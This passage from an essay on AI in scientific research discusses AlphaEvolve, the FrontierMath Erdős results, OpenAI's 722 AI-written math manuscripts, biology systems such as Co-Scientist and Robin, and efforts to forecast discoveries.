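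Writing a good evaluator can be a research project in itself. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev's group had an advantage because most of their mathematical problems already came with a number to make larger or smaller.

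AlphaEvolve's user sets the goal, and the system finds a way to reach it by partly guided trial and error. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, and probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. This is roughly what step 4 predicts. But one of AlphaEvolve's constructions led Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the project, to a better construction and a separate paper, which nobody had specified as a goal.

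### Open problems with an exact test

Most mathematical problems require a proof, which has no score to improve. But mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI used Lean in September 2026 to test AI systems on problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

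Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers the five conjectures Astra solved and the 56 others on which it completed at least two attempts.

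| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that in a set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a very large set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

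Astra's successes were clustered on particular problems. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the odds against six successes in a row on problem 74 would have been millions to one. For most problems, Astra evidently had either a very high chance of success or almost none. Repeating the attempt, or running many copies of the same system, therefore helps only with the few problems in between.

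Nobody seems to have known beforehand which problems could be solved. Bloom chose all 68 because they seemed difficult, and one of them was solved for $47. He could judge how valuable a solution would be, since the question was already on a list, but not how hard the solution would be to find.

The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each. The number of solved problems has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

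Even an exact test may take a lot of work to pass. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the proof was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it depended on an advanced result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model may therefore find a correct argument, but the money may run out before the argument is in a form that can be checked.

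That disproof is also some of the best evidence against step 4. According to Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought of applying to the problem. The question was 80 years old and the tools already existed, but the connection between them was an unknown unknown, as the connection between *Thermus aquaticus* and PCR had been. Jeannot still thinks nobody has proven that AI can produce a paradigm shift. The disproof doesn't settle that, but it shows that a machine working on a stated problem can find a connection nobody had thought to look for.

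### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. A model it had not released did most of the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI estimated that the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

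Outside checks are far from complete. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which appeared in late November, reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, the release includes only successes, as a collection of stories about lucky discoveries does.

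Lean can show that a proof is correct but not that anyone will learn from it. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Others were enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics.

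Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anybody at OpenAI thought of them and suspect that the model posed them itself. Infobae says OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, this matters for step 4, because Yanai and Lercher consider finding the question the hard part of a discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same point about their own test, which measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. But a machine can easily produce questions that nobody has asked, and mathematicians will need time to decide whether these were worth asking.

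They also need time to work out how new the answers are. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. OpenAI's later results are real advances on the known answers, but when the company announced ten results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

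### When the test is a laboratory experiment

In biology, a test may take weeks, cost thousands of dollars and still give an ambiguous result. AI systems therefore have to choose a few ideas in advance rather than try thousands and keep whatever works.

Google's Co-Scientist uses several copies of a language model to propose hypotheses, criticise each other's and rank them. A person then decides which to test. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes a trial with researchers at Imperial College London, who had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published their finding. They put the question to Co-Scientist, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched what they had found.

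The result was unpublished, so the system could not have looked it up. But New Scientist reported in 2025 that the team had given it one of their earlier papers, which contained a large part of the answer: these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses. José Penadés, who led the team, said that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. Putting the pieces together was still useful, and had taken his group years. But the group had also supplied the question, and it helps considerably to know that a question has an interesting answer.

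Robin, a system from the non-profit organisation FutureHouse, went a step further by interpreting experiments and proposing new ones. It was given only the goal of finding a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do it. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, Robin analysed the data, and a second round of tests pointed to ripasudil, which Japan had approved for glaucoma in 2014. Robin's result was a new connection between things already known. Clinical trials are needed to find out whether ripasudil helps patients.

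*Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such systems can reduce the scientist's role largely to setting the objective and supervising, and that people no longer necessarily make the main creative contribution. That may be true of Robin's choice of drug. In other cases it is hard to tell who contributed what. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Experiments can show whether the enzymes work, but not how much of the idea was already in the information people had given the model.

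### Research without an agreed test

Most research has no evaluator, and other researchers decide whether a result is convincing. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which reports two case studies of such research. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

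Two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's different answer harshly. Still, the pattern fits the evidence from other fields. Code can be tested quickly and fairly exactly by running it, and AI companies can train models on millions of examples of working code. They have no comparable supply of examples for deciding which experiment would settle a question, or when a result is too weak to report.

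### Can a language model predict the result?

An AI system that could predict which experiments would succeed would depend much less on quick tests. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave language models pairs of summaries of neuroscience papers, one genuine and one with the result changed. The models picked the genuine summary 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 human experts and 50% for guessing.

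The models might have seen the papers during training. Luo and colleagues checked whether the models predicted the genuine text unusually well, as they do with passages they have memorised, and found no sign of it. But a summary also contains the background and methods, written by people who already knew the result, so the wording may give a model hints that no funder would have before the experiment.

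Jiaxin Wen and colleagues set a harder test in 2025. They asked which of two competing ideas from AI research papers would do better on a standard benchmark. To keep the answers from leaking into the model's training data, they used papers published after that data ended. Ordinary language models, even very capable ones, did no better than guessing. But a model that they trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, was right 77% of the time. On questions about language research that human experts also answered, it scored 64% and the experts scored 49%. It also scored 64% on unpublished ideas, which offer the best protection against leaks.

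This is a clear advantage over people, and probably useful. A laboratory that can test only one idea from each pair would choose the better one 64 times in 100 instead of about 50. NIH reviewers did worse with pairs of well-rated grants (54%), but the tasks are too different to compare fairly. Both ideas in each of Wen's pairs aim at the same goal, and the benchmark clearly shows within days which is better, whereas NIH reviewers compare projects with different goals that may take a decade to yield benefits.

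Judging a single idea by how promising it sounds seems to work less well. Chenglei Si and colleagues had found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In 2025 they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from one of the two sources. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. Compared with the scores given before the ideas were carried out, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures.

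Some systems learn from experts' first impressions. Khosrowi describes one, SciMuse, which generated research ideas for 110 research group leaders. They rated 4,400 suggestions for interest, and gave nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5. The developers then trained programs to predict these ratings, so that the programs could judge new ideas when no experts were available. Such a program may predict very well what will interest an expert, but Si's experiment suggests that an idea's initial appeal is only loosely related to how good it will look after somebody has done the work.

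### Forecasting what scientists will find

A program can look at who is in a position to have an idea instead of judging the idea itself. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans did this in 2023 for materials science and medicine. If a scientist who has worked on a certain material writes a paper with another who studies magnetism, one of them is quite likely to wonder whether the material is magnetic. Sourati and Evans built a network that linked scientists to the materials and properties in their papers, and had a program follow its links at random. If these random walks often led from a property to a particular material, the program predicted that scientists would soon report a connection between the two.

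Adding information about scientists improved the forecasts by up to 400% over methods that used only the content of papers. This is good evidence that many discoveries come from combinations already within reach, as the long lists of simultaneous discoveries also suggest. But the program succeeded by predicting what people would think of. The discoveries it identifies will probably happen anyway, so a funder's money would make more difference elsewhere.

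Sourati and Evans therefore also reversed the method to look for combinations that seemed scientifically promising but that few scientists were in a position to notice. They called these hypotheses "alien". This comes closer to a search for unknown unknowns than anything else described here, but the program can combine only materials and properties that already have names.

Other programs also try to forecast impact. Khosrowi cites work by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, who predicted which pairs of concepts that had never appeared together in a paper would later become highly cited. 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs, more than any committee could consider, so a program can identify many unknown unknowns by listing every pair.

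A program could correctly predict a discovery and still miss its value, as *Thermus aquaticus* shows. If a program had picked out the pair "*Thermus aquaticus*" and "DNA-copying enzyme" in 1970, it would have been right, because biologists isolated the enzyme in 1976. But PCR wasn't invented until 1983, so no pair of existing concepts would have included it. A forecaster who measured success by citations over the next few years would have recorded a minor paper on an unusual microbe.

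Another difficulty is that forecasts about research, like predictions about careers, can change what they forecast, which Khosrowi calls performativity. A forecast that researchers will combine two topics may come true only because a funding agency believed it and paid them to do so.

The training data add to the problem. Programs learn from published research, which is a heavily filtered sample of all the ideas scientists have had, so they learn which ideas tend to get chosen, funded and published. Khosrowi points out that a researcher might learn more from hearing about promising directions that people are unlikely to pursue. Few of those directions are in the published record, so it offers little evidence about which of them would have been fruitful.

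### More papers on fewer topics

AI already seems to be affecting what scientists study, even without such forecasts. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues, including Evans, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI tools. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier. But the papers that used AI covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower, and the scientists who built on them engaged with each other's work 22% less.

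These comparisons are observational. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and would have published more anyway. Much of the AI in the study was specialised software for analysing data, so the results may not apply to systems that propose hypotheses. The 5% narrowing is small compared with the threefold difference in output.

Hao and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, where it works best. This likely cause is more worrying than the size of the effect. Each scientist benefits from moving to such a subject, but together they leave other areas less explored. For example, a microbiologist who chose subjects with plenty of data would not have gone to Yellowstone in 1966, because nobody had a large collection of data on life in near-boiling water.
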